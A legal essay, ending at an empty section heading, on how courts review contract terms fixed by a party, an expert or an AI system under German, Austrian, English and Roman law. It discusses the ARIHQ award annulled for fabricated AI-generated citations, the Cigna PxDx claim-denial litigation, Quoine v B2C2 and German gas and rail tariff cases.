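# Reviewing discretionary AI decisions: reasonable determination, free discretion and manifest inequity

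## Letting someone else fix a contract term: the basic rules

Parties to a contract sometimes deliberately leave a term open, such as the price, the rent or a bonus, and let one of them or an outsider fix it later. Fixing the term is called a determination. It is a third-party determination when an outsider does it and both parties have agreed to accept the result. Every contract law in Europe permits third-party determination, and most also permit determination by one of the parties, so courts have had a long time to work out when a disappointed party may escape the result. The courts had human decision-makers in mind, but an AI system can take the same place in the contract, so their rules are the natural starting point for judging its output.

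Suppose the owner of a third of a small engineering company wants to sell her shares to her partner. She thinks they are worth €5.5 million and he thinks €4 million. Neither wants to lose the deal, so they sign a contract that lets an independent accountant set the price he considers fair to both. After reading the books and visiting the factory, he sets it at €4.5 million. Jones's *Expert Determination in Commercial Contracts* lists share sales as a standard use of such clauses in English practice, alongside rent reviews and the pricing of extra work on building sites. English lawyers call the outsider an expert and the process expert determination.

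Instead of an accountant, the parties could agree to use a valuation model that takes in the accounts, the order book and recent sales of similar firms, and returns a binding price with a page of reasons. If it returns €4.5 million, the seller is as unhappy as before, and her chances in court again depend on what task the clause assigned and how wrong the answer must be before a judge will disregard it.

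### Why parties leave a term open, and why the answer binds them

Parties often let someone else fix a term because they cannot agree on it or lack the expertise to settle it. Kleinschmidt (2012), in *Contractual Terms, Subsequent Determination*, adds reasons of timing. Settling the term now may cost too much or require information that nobody has yet, or delivery may be years away, by which time the market will have moved. The Austrian study *Gegenstand und Gang der Untersuchung* gives the everyday example of a customer who urgently needs spare parts and hardly cares what they cost. Its more important example is the long-term contract. A business with many identical customer contracts cannot renegotiate each one when its costs rise, so it reserves a right to adjust the price itself.

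The original legal concern about letting someone else fix a contract term was definiteness. A court cannot order someone to pay an unknown sum, so the content of a contract must be fixed or at least capable of being fixed. An agreed mechanism for setting the missing term meets that requirement. It also stops a party who regrets the bargain from walking away on the ground that the price was never settled.

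Kleinschmidt (2012), in *Die Bestimmung durch einen Dritten im Europäischen Vertragsrecht*, argues that the seller is bound by the accountant's figure, even though she never agreed to the figure itself, because she and the buyer made a submission agreement in which each promised the other to accept what he decided. The parties give the accountant his power, and in doing so they use their freedom of contract rather than give it up. French lawyers reach a similar result by treating the outsider as the joint agent of both sides. Kleinschmidt objects that this approach bases the limits of the outsider's power on his relationship with the parties, when they should follow from what the parties promised each other.

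Two limits follow from the submission argument. If the accountant exceeds his mandate, meaning what the parties authorised him to decide and by what method, his figure does not bind them, because they never submitted to it. The argument also depends on real consent. Kleinschmidt accepts that where one side has put the clause into its standard terms, the other may not have exercised any real choice, and that a court may then have to review the result whatever the clause provides. Both limits also apply to the valuation model. A seller who negotiated which model to use, and on what data, has fully submitted to its output, while a customer who merely ticked a box has submitted only formally.

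### The scheme of the German Civil Code

Germany has the most complete statutory scheme, five short sections that apply to every type of contract.

Section 315 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, 1956) applies when one party fixes a contract term. "In case of doubt", that party must choose by *billiges Ermessen*, or reasonable determination, which means a choice that is fair to both sides in the circumstances. This is a presumption, which the parties can displace. An unfair choice does not bind the other side, and the court sets the term instead. Under section 316, if the parties named no price, the person entitled to the payment may, as a rule, fix it.

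Section 317 extends the presumption of reasonable determination to third parties. If the parties appoint several people to name a sum and their figures differ, the average applies unless the contract provides otherwise. Under section 318, the third party makes the determination by declaring it to either side. After that, only the contracting parties can challenge it for mistake, threats or deceit, and they must do so promptly after learning of the ground. An accountant who later notices that he misread a balance sheet therefore cannot withdraw his figure, but the buyer or the seller can challenge it.

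Under section 319, when a third party must decide reasonably, the decision fails to bind only if it is manifestly inequitable (*offenbar unbillig*). The court then decides by judgment, as it does if the third party cannot or will not decide, or takes too long. The parties may instead grant free discretion (*freies Belieben*), which lets the third party decide as they like, with no duty to be fair in content. In that case the court will not replace a missing decision, and the contract fails. Kleinschmidt explains that parties who grant so much freedom trust one particular person, and that a judge would have no objective standard for deciding in that person's place.

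| Who chooses, and how | Sections | When the choice does not bind | If there is no valid choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party, by reasonable determination | 315, 316 | It is unfair | The court sets the term |
| A third party, by reasonable determination | 317, 319(1) | It is manifestly inequitable | The court sets the term |
| A third party, in free discretion | 319(2) | It is illegal or against public policy | The contract fails |

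### Setting a term, finding a fact, judging a dispute

The accountant in the share sale was asked for the price *he* considered fair. The contract had no price until he named one, so his decision completed the bargain. If the clause had instead promised the seller "one third of the company's market value on 31 December", the parties would have set the price themselves without knowing the figure, and the accountant's job would have been to work out that figure.

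German lawyers have used this distinction since a 1919 judgment of the Reichsgericht, then the supreme court, and they recognise two kinds of finding. An expert may clarify a term that is already objectively fixed, such as the customary local rent, a bank's usual interest rate or the value of a departing shareholder's stake. An expert may also establish a fact on which a payment depends only indirectly, such as the cause of a fire, a policyholder's degree of disability or whether noise exceeded a technical norm. In both cases the expert creates no new term, but the finding binds the court on a fact that the judge would otherwise have decided on the evidence.

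The drafters of the German Code left out fact-finding, although Weismann pointed to the gap in 1889. German lawyers still argue over whether sections 317 to 319 or the rules on arbitration should fill it. Many legal systems apply the rules on determination to fact-finding by analogy. In Germany the test then becomes manifest incorrectness, because a measurement can hardly be unfair.

The gap matters because finding is much more common than completing the contract. The official commentaries on two sets of European model rules describe price-fixing by third parties as frequent in international contracts. The Austrian study could not confirm this in Austrian and German case law; for Austria, it found only one, older decision on a purchase price. The border between the two tasks is also unclear. Lawyers usually class the search for an "appropriate" fee as clarification, yet in 1975 the Austrian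 Supreme Court treated a decision on the value of a plot of land as completing the contract. A few words in the clause can change whether a valuation model is clarifying the contract or completing it.

Some clauses involve no determination. If the price follows a published index or the market price, there is no choice to review. But this holds only if neither party controls the factor the price depends on. In an Austrian case from 1974, the buyers of flats had to pay according to the "actually expended building costs". The jurist Franz Bydlinski pointed out that the seller could push those costs up as it pleased, so the seller was really setting the price. The same concern applies to a pricing formula or model that one party owns, feeds and updates. It resembles an index if both sides can run it on agreed data and get the same number, but not if one side picks the data.

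Arbitration is different because an arbitrator judges a dispute, must hear both sides and decides on what they put forward. In an English case of 1885, *Re Dawdy*, Lord Esher contrasted this with the valuer, who may decide "solely by the use of his eyes, his knowledge and his skill". According to Jones, English and Canadian judges treat rival submissions and a duty to give a reasoned judgment as signs of arbitration, and reliance on personal expertise as a sign of an expert. The contract's label is not decisive. The distinction is important in England because the courts supervise arbitrations under the Arbitration Act 1996.

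Many legal systems try to distinguish arbitrators from experts by purpose, with arbitrators resolving disputes and experts completing contracts. Kleinschmidt thinks this often fails in practice and leaves the court to work out what the parties intended. The distinction is now even harder to draw because many commercial contracts send entire disputes to an "expert". A valuation model that calculates a figure from accounts is plainly on the valuer's side of Lord Esher's line, but this is much less clear for a model that receives written arguments from both parties and decides who wins.

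### What the decision-maker owes and what the court checks

Kleinschmidt distinguishes the decision standard, which governs how the decision-maker must decide, from the review standard, which sets how wrong a decision must be before a court overturns it. On his account, a court reviewing the accountant's price enforces the limits within which the parties agreed to accept the result. It has no general task of enforcing the accountant's duty to set a fair price, and the agreed limits can be much wider than that duty.

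Suppose a court, after hearing evidence, would put the fair price of the shares at €5 million and regard anything under €4.7 million as unfair. If the contract let the buyer set the price and he chose €4.5 million, his choice would not be binding under section 315. If the accountant chose the same price, it would very probably be binding. He was also required to set a fair price, but his was only 10 per cent too low. Potschka (2021), in *Determination of an Obligation by a Third Party and "Apparent Inequity"*, reports that German courts take a deviation of more than 20 or 25 per cent as their guide to manifest inequity.

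The two outcomes differ for good reason. A party who sets the price has an obvious motive to abuse the power, while a neutral outsider normally has none. The parties also chose the outsider for his expertise, and strict review would replace his opinion with the judge's. The Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules from 2000, instead apply the same test to both and let a court replace a term only if it is "grossly unreasonable".

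English law is Kleinschmidt's best evidence that the standard an expert must meet can differ completely from the standard courts apply on review. English judges imply a term that the expert must decide fairly, but they do not generally review the decision for fairness, and it can bind the parties even if the expert made a gross mistake. Some scholars have instead linked the two standards. One commentator on the UNIDROIT Principles, international model rules for commercial contracts, inferred from the lack of any special review of third-party prices that the third party has no duty to be reasonable. Kleinschmidt persuasively replies that people who hire a neutral outsider want a sensible decision and may also want to end the dispute, so limited review can help end it without removing the duty to be reasonable.

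An instruction to the valuation model to "find a price fair to both sides" therefore sets the standard for its decision, but not how far from fair the price can be before a court will intervene.

Both halves of the scheme are old. The jurists of the *ius commune*, the learned law that medieval and early modern Europe built on Roman texts, distinguished *arbitrium boni viri*, the judgement of a fair person, from *arbitrium merum*, sheer choice. Roman sales law required a certain price and did not let either party fix it alone, because that would have removed the protection that bargaining gives. Whether a third party could fix it was controversial until the emperor Justinian ruled that such a sale was valid if the third party actually named a price. Potschka explains that this price could not then be challenged. In partnership law, by contrast, a court could correct a third party's division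 of the partners' shares if it showed *manifesta iniquitas*, manifest inequity. The German Code made the partnership rule general. The Austrian Code of 1812 did not, and allowed a challenge to a third party's sale price only for extreme disproportion. Austrian courts later adopted the German test.

### Prices, pay, values and claims

*Gegenstand und Gang der Untersuchung* collects Austrian decisions that show everyday uses of these powers. Banks adjust the interest on running loans, a gas supplier changes its tariff, and an employer sets a bonus. In each of these cases one party chooses, so the court starts with the stricter kind of review. In other cases, experts value company shares and rents, or establish the cause and amount of a loss or the degree of a disability under an insurance policy. Much of this is work on records and figures, which a deployer (the person or organisation using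 an AI system to make or prepare a decision) could give to a model without changing the contract.

Insurance also shows that these rules apply only where the parties have agreed to be bound by a determination. If the policy provides that both sides will accept an independent finding of disability, the finding binds them within the limits already described. If the insurer merely runs its own software, arrives at 20 per cent and pays accordingly, the policyholder has not agreed to be bound by the result. The 20 per cent is then the insurer's opinion of what it owes, and a court can decide the question afresh.

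## Whose decision an AI decision is

If the insurer and the policyholder had agreed in the policy to accept whatever the disability software returned, the same 20 per cent would bind them both unless it was manifestly incorrect. Because the software would be identical in both situations, a court cannot choose a review standard by asking how a system works or how accurate it is. It must first decide whose decision the output is, and it will find most of the answer in the contract.

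An AI system can occupy four positions in a contract, and each gives the court a different place to start.

| What the system does | Whose decision it is | Where review starts in German law |
|---|---|---|
| One party runs it to make its own choice | That party's | Fairness |
| Both parties agree to accept its output | A neutral third party's | Manifest inequity or manifest incorrectness |
| A chosen expert uses it and adopts the result | The expert's | The standard that applies to the expert |
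| It decides in place of the person the contract requires | Not the required person's | Whether there is a valid decision at all |

The litigation has been about where one of these positions ends and another begins. In Germany, the question was whether a computerised valuation service could be a neutral expert. In Quebec and California, it was whether a person had used a program as a tool or had merely signed off on its output.

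### One party's tool

When a gas supplier lets a model set its tariff, the tariff is still the supplier's decision. The customer can ask a court to review the price for fairness, just as if a manager had set it. This is true even if the supplier rents the model from an independent company, because the customer never agreed to accept that company's figures.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 to support automation in international contracts, including the use of AI (UN Information Service, 2024). States can enact it as their own law. Article 7 deals with the attribution of a system's actions, and article 8 deals with unexpected actions. The order makes sense, since a court has to know whose action it is dealing with before it can decide what follows if nobody expected it.

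UNCITRAL defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without a natural person having to review the action or intervene. This includes non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input. UNCITRAL's rules apply to performing a contract as well as forming one, so they cover a tariff that a model sets during a supply contract.

Attribution establishes only whose act a decision was. After a court attributes the tariff to the supplier, it must still look to the contract and national law to determine how closely it may examine the price.

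### A data line as a neutral expert

On 17 January 2013 the German Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled on car valuations taken directly from a computer. The judgment, *Offenbar unrichtiges Schiedsgutachten* (2013), case III ZR 11/12, is the closest German precedent for a valuation model.

The claimant, an authorised car dealer, and two sister companies arranged leases between their customers and a leasing company in the manufacturer's group. When a lease ended, the leasing company could require the dealer to buy the returned car. The price depended largely on what a dealer would pay for such a car. Under the 2002 leasing agreement, an organisation of automotive experts "currently" determined that figure from the year of manufacture and actual mileage, ignoring the car's condition. The leasing company was to send the data by computer and give the dealer the valuation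 report.

The valuation organisation had its own, much older contract with the leasing company. In 1987 they had agreed to set up a data line to the organisation's in-house computer so that the leasing company could call up "short valuations" to settle its leases. Under this contract, the line carried only computed data, the valuation followed the user's specifications, and no engineer's service was included. The printouts were titled "valuation report/computed data". They named the leasing company at the top as both sender and recipient and gave the valuation organisation's address at the bottom.

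The dealer complained that the figures from January to November 2008 were out of line with the market. It put the group's loss at €134,513.31 and sued the valuation organisation and a subsidiary, but not the leasing company. The regional court in Stuttgart found the claim justified in principle. The appeal court dismissed it, reasoning that the organisation had acted as a neutral expert, that its manifestly incorrect figures did not bind the dealer, and that the dealer could get its money back from the leasing company.

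The Federal Court overturned the dismissal because the appeal court had misjudged the valuer's liability, but it accepted the classification as a possible reading of the dealer's case. It said that the value of a car is a typical fact for an expert to find, and that the finding binds the parties unless it is manifestly incorrect, meaning that the error would be obvious to an informed and impartial observer. The court was willing to apply this rule to figures retrieved over a data line.

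It also did not matter that only the leasing company had engaged the organisation. One party may hire the expert alone, as long as it is clearly disclosed that the expert is working for both sides as a neutral third party, not as a private adviser to whoever pays.

All of this rested on the dealer's pleaded allegations that both sides had submitted to the judgment of a neutral expert body, and that this body had known for years that its figures fixed the price. The organisation argued that it had only let the leasing company query a computer and had no duty to check or correct the "Schwacke values", which come from a German used-car price guide. The Federal Court sent the case back so that the appeal court could hear the organisation's evidence and decide what the 1987 contract meant and whether the organisation had ever undertaken to act as an expert. It was also still undecided whether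 the organisation had breached a duty and whether a breach had caused the loss.

Under this precedent, a valuation can therefore count as an expert determination even if no human valuer looked at the car. The precedent is narrow, though, because the expert was the organisation behind the computer, and the court did not decide whether a company that merely supplies computed figures also acts as an expert.

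The same argument could easily arise over the valuation model in the share sale. The buyer and seller might agree to accept the model's price, while the model vendor's terms, which only the buyer has signed, exclude any professional valuation. On Kleinschmidt's account, the price binds the buyer and seller because they promised each other to accept it, so the vendor's disclaimer need not release them. The disclaimer could still change how the output is classified. If nobody undertook to value the shares, the output looks more like an entry in a published price list, and a court may have little to review beyond whether the parties looked up the right entry.

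As the phrase about the user's specifications in the 1987 contract illustrates, a model is close to being one party's own tool if only that party supplies its inputs, however independent the vendor is. The parties can avoid most of this problem by agreeing on the model, its version and its inputs in the contract between them, and by making sure that both receive the full output.

### An arbitrator who did not check

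An accountant still makes the determination if he uses a model to collect comparable sales, tests its figure against his own judgement and then signs. If he copies the figure without checking it, the parties have not received the determination they chose him to make.

The Cour supérieure du Québec dealt with this problem in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (*ARIHQ v Santé Québec*), decided on 22 April 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an arbitral award drafted by AI.

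A residential care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for places it had kept available. A national agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the provider did not give notice until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from an agreed list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim as out of time.

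The arbitrator's award cited an article that nobody could find and three court decisions that did not exist. The reference numbers given for those decisions led to unrelated cases. He also cited an arbitral award that Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist. He had cited it about a time limit set by contract, but a real decision with a similar reference number concerned a time limit in the province's labour code. He cited no other authorities except in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

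Justice Martin Sheehan could annul the award if the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure in a way that damaged the integrity of the process. He could not annul it for being wrong, because Quebec law does not let a court re-examine the merits of an arbitration. Even a mistake about a mandatory rule is no ground for annulment. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that arbitrator decide. He added that writing reasons is a check, because a decision-maker who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it was mistaken. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, which rules out letting an outsider shape the result.

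The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. The judge held that proof on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, was enough. Since every legal source supporting the reasoning was invented, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

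It is questionable whether the invented citations show that Jeanniot delegated his decision. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports that he later told the journal *Global Arbitration Review* that he had drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, and had not checked them. If so, he failed to verify his reasons but did not let a machine decide the case. The result was also defensible. As the judge pointed out, Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable 120-day notice clause in a construction contract, although another arbitrator had reached a different result in a dispute raising the same question as Jeanniot's. The judge answered that a party could reasonably think proper checking would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. That is a sound reason for annulling the award even if Jeanniot's account is true.

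The judgment of the Cour supérieure du Québec is less convincing in a more general passage, which lists an inability to exercise discretion among the risks of AI on the ground that computer programs follow programmed logic to a predetermined result. That is true of traditional rule-based programs, but in the next item on the list the judge himself described AI as statistical and as learning from data. The annulment does not rest on this passage, so a later court could accept the ruling on delegation without accepting that no AI system can weigh circumstances.

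The judge also limited his ruling in several ways:

- Decision-makers may use researchers, clerks, translation aids and notes prepared by lawyers, and may consult colleagues, provided that they remain responsible for the reasons.
- An award does not fall merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool. The use may have been minimal, or the point at issue minor.
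- A court must weigh the nature of the failing, the damage to the integrity of the process and the effect on the award.
- On an ordinary appeal, or where a court reviews a decision for reasonableness, a correct or reasonable decision might survive the same failing. The judge left this undecided.

He also distinguished two Canadian immigration cases in which applicants had complained that officials used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that displays case files more conveniently. The Federal Court dismissed the complaints because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. The government department also said that the program contained no decision-making algorithm.

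*ARIHQ* applies only partly to expert determination. A valuer has no judicial deliberations to keep secret and may not have to give reasons. But the parties still chose a particular person, which matters most where they gave that person free discretion. If a share sale agreement names an accountant personally and the accountant adopts a model's output unchecked, a party can object that the accountant never made a determination. That objection does not arise if the agreement names the model instead, because the parties got what they chose. The law may not allow parties to choose a model as arbitrator. Mayer Brown note that in France only a natural person may act as an arbitrator.

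### A doctor who only presses the button

Contracts often require an office-holder or a professional to decide, without naming anyone. Customers of Cigna, a large American health insurer, alleged that under the health plans it administered, a "Medical Director" was to determine whether treatment was medically necessary, but that a system called PxDx made these decisions. They said PxDx compared claims with pre-set criteria, and Cigna's doctors then rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they alleged, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

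Cigna replied that its doctors were using the system, so doctors were making the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading of the plans in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the main ruling so far in *Kisting-Leung v Cigna*. Under the federal law on employee benefit plans, a court decides afresh what a plan means unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret it, in which case the court intervenes only if the administrator abuses that discretion. The judge did not decide which standard applied, because Cigna's interpretation failed even the more lenient abuse-of-discretion standard. He held that the plan's wording could not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

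He reached the same view on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even supervise the algorithm.

Because this was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge had to treat the customers' allegations as true, and he made no finding on whether Cigna's doctors had behaved in this way. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm", and denied that its decisions on these customers' claims broke the federal statute. No court has ruled on the merits. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), by August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027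 about whether the case could proceed as a class action.

The judge dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The complaint about who had made the decisions still went ahead. A customer may therefore have a case against the way an insurer decides before showing that the decision was wrong.

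The US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx, because the system had never reviewed their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary.

Neither the Quebec nor the California judge treated a human signature as sufficient, but they relied on different evidence. Justice Sheehan relied on defects in the finished award, while Judge Drozd looked at the alleged process, especially how much time the doctors spent. Evidence about the process will matter more as AI systems improve, because a competent model may not invent cases. Judge Drozd's reasoning did not depend on how sophisticated the program was. If a plan requires a doctor's decision, an insurer breaches it by automating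 refusals, whether it uses a simple list of codes or the most capable model available.

### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal rules depend on what a decision-maker knew or intended, such as whether they exploited another person's mistake. A court cannot question a program about its decision, so it has to identify a person whose knowledge or intent it can assess. The leading decision on how to do this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

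Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with software written almost entirely by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. The software calculated its prices from other traders' orders. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he gave the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, to keep it running. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to adjust its own trading program, which then lost access to outside market prices. On 19 April B2C2's software sold 309 ether in 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the going rate, and received roughly 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

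Quoine argued that the buyers had traded under a mistake, so the contracts were void or could be set aside. It wanted the court to ask what the traders would have agreed if they had met on an exchange floor just before the deal. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to let their programs contract without anyone checking the trades first. B2C2's program was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input, and it did only what its programmer had set it to do. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. It found no basis for relief, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

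This method works because Boonen could explain where the 10 came from, but nobody can do the same for the output of a learned model. Its developers choose the training data and method, and training then adjusts a vast number of numerical weights that turn inputs into outputs. No programmer decided that an engineering company with these accounts and this order book is worth €4.5 million, and the developers have probably never heard of the company. Fixed settings may make such a model repeatable, and in that sense deterministic, but its output still cannot be traced to a choice by its programmer. In a working paper on its model law, UNCITRAL also noted that it may be hard to explain what an AI system did and to trace the result to the will of a particular party.

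Part of the Singapore approach is still useful. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered what the programmer, or the person running the algorithm, learned between programming and the making of the contract, since someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it deserves no protection. With a learned model, this later knowledge, usually the deployer's, becomes the main inquiry. A court can examine the instructions the deployer wrote, the test results it saw and the complaints it received.

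In the case of the German car valuations, the valuation organisation said it had told the leasing company about faulty data and had trusted it to take suitable steps towards the dealers. A company that receives such a warning and still demands the computed prices knows that they are unreliable, even if it did not write the program.

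## Reasonable determination: reviewing a choice made by one of the parties

A gas supplier's tariff is the supplier's own choice even if a model calculates it, so section 315 of the German Civil Code applies. The supplier makes the choice by declaring it to the customer, and a court sets the price instead if the tariff is unfair or the supplier takes too long to set it.

Ordinary unfairness is enough for a court to intervene, because the supplier keeps any overcharge. If courts overlooked small overcharges, suppliers would have a good reason to make them.

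A supplier does not deserve the leniency courts show to a neutral valuer just because its model has no stake in the outcome. The supplier chooses what the model optimises, which data it receives and whether to act on its output, and the supplier collects the money. If anything, a model trained to maximise revenue strengthens the case for strict review, because it may find profitable overcharges that a manager would have missed.

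### When there is a choice to review

Section 315 applies directly only if the parties agreed that one of them would fix a term later, which excludes much algorithmic pricing. An online shop may show each visitor a different price, but a buyer who clicks has agreed to the price shown. The section can still apply to ongoing contracts, such as loans, energy supply or subscriptions, in which the company changes the price after the customer has signed up. For example, Amazon's German terms for Prime membership, as quoted in a judgment on the website of the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, allow Amazon to adjust the fee by reasonable determination and leave section 315 unaffected.

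If the contract settles the whole calculation, as when it ties the price to a published index, a court has no discretion to review. The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled in a 2006 district heating case, reproduced in Haufe's *Preisgestaltung eines Fernwärmeversorgungsunternehmens*, that a price clause escapes fairness review if its agreed factors leave no discretion. When software applies such a formula, a customer can complain only that it calculated wrongly. A learned model leaves the supplier discretion, even if it always returns the same price for the same data, because the contract does not dictate that price and the supplier could have used another model.

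If the power is in a company's standard terms, the court first checks whether the clause is valid and, only if it is, whether the company used it fairly, as Bornhofen and Bühler explain in *Grundsätzliches zum Leistungsbestimmungsrecht (§ 315 BGB)*. The clause is valid only if the company has a legitimate interest in changing the term by itself and the clause says on what occasion and under what conditions it may do so. The BGH accepted a clause under which a company checked every three years whether a usage fee was still customary in the area or otherwise appropriate, and then adjusted it by reasonable determination. But a company may not reserve a right to change its prices whenever its own suppliers change theirs. A clause providing that "our AI system sets the price from time to time" would probably be invalid, since customers could not tell when or why their price might change.

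### The test of fairness

The BGH's *Bemessung des Baukostenvorschusses durch den Gasnetzbetreiber* (2014) states the test compactly. The Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator, wanted to appeal against a ruling on what a gas network operator could charge customers towards construction costs. The BGH refused because its case law had already settled how to review such charges. Fairness limits the operator's discretion. A court or regulator reviewing the charge weighs the interests of both sides objectively, then asks whether the operator stayed within those limits and whether irrelevant or arbitrary motives determined the charge.

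The test only sets limits, so several prices can be fair. If any price between €104 and €109 is fair, the supplier may charge €109, even if the judge would have chosen €106.

The limits depend on the contract. In a decision on rail charges, the BGH (2011) looked at the parties' interests, the purpose of the contract and the importance of the service being paid for. Bornhofen and Bühler add what is usual in comparable contracts. The purpose of the power often matters most. If a supplier may adjust its price to pass on costs, the court will look mainly at costs, but if a landlord may adjust the rent to keep it at the local level, the court will need evidence of local rents.

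The 2014 decision also warns courts against looking only at the result. It borrows the administrative law idea that an official can misuse a discretion without exceeding its limits, and applies it to private parties. This matters for AI systems because an ordinary-looking price may rest on information that the supplier should not have used.

The trial court is mainly responsible for applying the test. The BGH intervenes only if that court misunderstood the concept of fairness, exceeded its latitude or started from a wrong legal premise. Two trial courts could therefore reach different results on similar tariffs, and both judgments could stand.

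### Gas bills and cancelled trains

The BGH's *Gasvollversorgungsvertrag. Tarifkunden. Billigkeitskontrolle im Rahmen der Preisbestimmung*, decided on 19 November 2008, shows how the test works in practice. The customer had bought gas from the same supplier since 1983. In 2005 the supplier raised the price per kilowatt-hour from 3.05 cents to 3.56 and then to 4.01, and it changed the price again in 2006. The customer called the increases unfair and kept paying the old price plus 2 per cent, leaving €594.84 of the supplier's charges unpaid. The regional court in Duisburg rejected the supplier's claim because the supplier had not explained how it calculated its whole price or shown what it paid for gas.

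The BGH overturned this decision. The customer had accepted earlier bills without objecting within a reasonable time, so the 3.05 cents counted as an agreed price and courts could review only the increase. It made no difference that he had no other gas supplier. Parliament had repeatedly declined to regulate these tariffs, and a court would have been regulating them if it had reviewed the whole price.

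Passing on higher purchase costs is fair in principle. It protects the supplier's margin and spares customers the surcharge the supplier would otherwise add at the start to cover the risk. The supplier may raise its price to keep its profit from shrinking, but not to earn more than before. By its own account, its purchase costs rose by 0.998 cents between the start of 2004 and the end of 2005, while the price rose by only 0.96 cents. If that was true, and no savings offset the higher costs, the price increase was fair. The BGH sent the case back for the lower court to hear the evidence.

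The supplier must deduct savings elsewhere in its gas business from any cost increase it passes on, but it need not use savings from electricity or water to subsidise gas. It also may not pass on higher purchase prices that it accepted without looking for cheaper alternatives. The supplier argued that it was among the cheapest in Germany. The BGH rejected this argument because the supplier had not shown that the other suppliers worked in comparable areas, and the court left open whether such comparisons could ever justify an increase.

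The rule about accepted prices could be harsh on customers of an automated system. A model can raise a tariff by a euro every month at almost no cost to the supplier. Under the 2008 reasoning, if a customer overlooks the first five increases, they may become part of the agreed price, leaving only the sixth open to challenge.

The rail decision of 2011 concerned a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that ran nearly all of Germany's rail network. In December 2007 it raised the fees that train companies paid for cancelling booked slots. A freight company objected, kept paying the old fees and won in all three courts. A fair fee depended on the operator's lost income and extra administrative work, minus the expenses it saved and any income from letting the slot to someone else. The operator had to prove that its fee was fair, but it gave no figures for any of these.

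The operator had to calculate its charges in the same way for every train company, but the BGH held that courts could still review them in individual cases. A general tariff can be unfair to the customer who sues, even if others keep paying it for now. A supplier therefore cannot defend a price set by a model merely by showing that the model treats all customers alike.

European Union law has since changed the position in both industries. The regulation that had allowed gas suppliers to change standard tariffs did not meet EU transparency requirements, so in 2015 the BGH's *Tarifkundenvertrag zur Gasversorgung* gave up the view that it granted them a power of reasonable determination. In an electricity case, the BGH (2016) filled the gap by interpreting the contract. The supplier may pass on increases in its own costs that savings do not offset, and must take falling costs into account in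 the same way when it adjusts the tariff. The resulting price counts as agreed, so courts do not review it further under section 315. The calculation is the same as in the 2008 case, but its legal basis is now the interpretation of the contract. For rail, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2017 that a directive barred ordinary courts from reviewing track charges for fairness case by case. Outside such special rules, section 315 still governs powers that a contract grants.

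### A tariff that rises from 100 to 118

Suppose a heating contract lets the supplier adjust the monthly tariff by reasonable determination when its costs change. The customer has accepted a tariff of €100. The cost of supplying her rises by €9, and the supplier's AI system raises the tariff to €118. Half of the increase appears to be extra profit, but whether it is depends on other facts. The table applies the reasoning of the 2008 gas case to some of them.

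| What the evidence shows | Highest fair tariff |
|---|---|
| Costs rose by €9 and nothing else changed | €109 |
| The supplier also saved €4 elsewhere in its heating business | €105 |
| It saved the €4 in an unrelated business | €109 |
| It could have avoided €3 of the €9 by buying sensibly | €106 |
| Costs had also risen by €9 the year before, and it had not yet passed this on | €118 |

The last row follows from the period the BGH used in 2008. The court counted cost increases from the start of 2004, although the first disputed price increase came a year later.

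Real limits are less exact than these. If the original €100 consisted of €90 in costs and €10 in profit, a supplier that keeps its profit at €10 would charge €109, and one that keeps it at 10 per cent of the price would charge €110. The ban on additional profit favours €109, but a court could accept €110 because it preserves the existing margin. Different ways of dividing shared costs among customers may widen the range further. Unless the supplier has other costs to recover, none of these differences would bring the price close to €118.

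If the contract instead let the supplier keep its tariff at the customary local level, and comparable suppliers charged about €118, the increase could be fair whatever happened to costs. The comparison would need care because every supplier's price might be unfair. The Duisburg court thought this conceivable, and it is more plausible if the suppliers all use similar pricing software.

### Charging more to customers who will not leave

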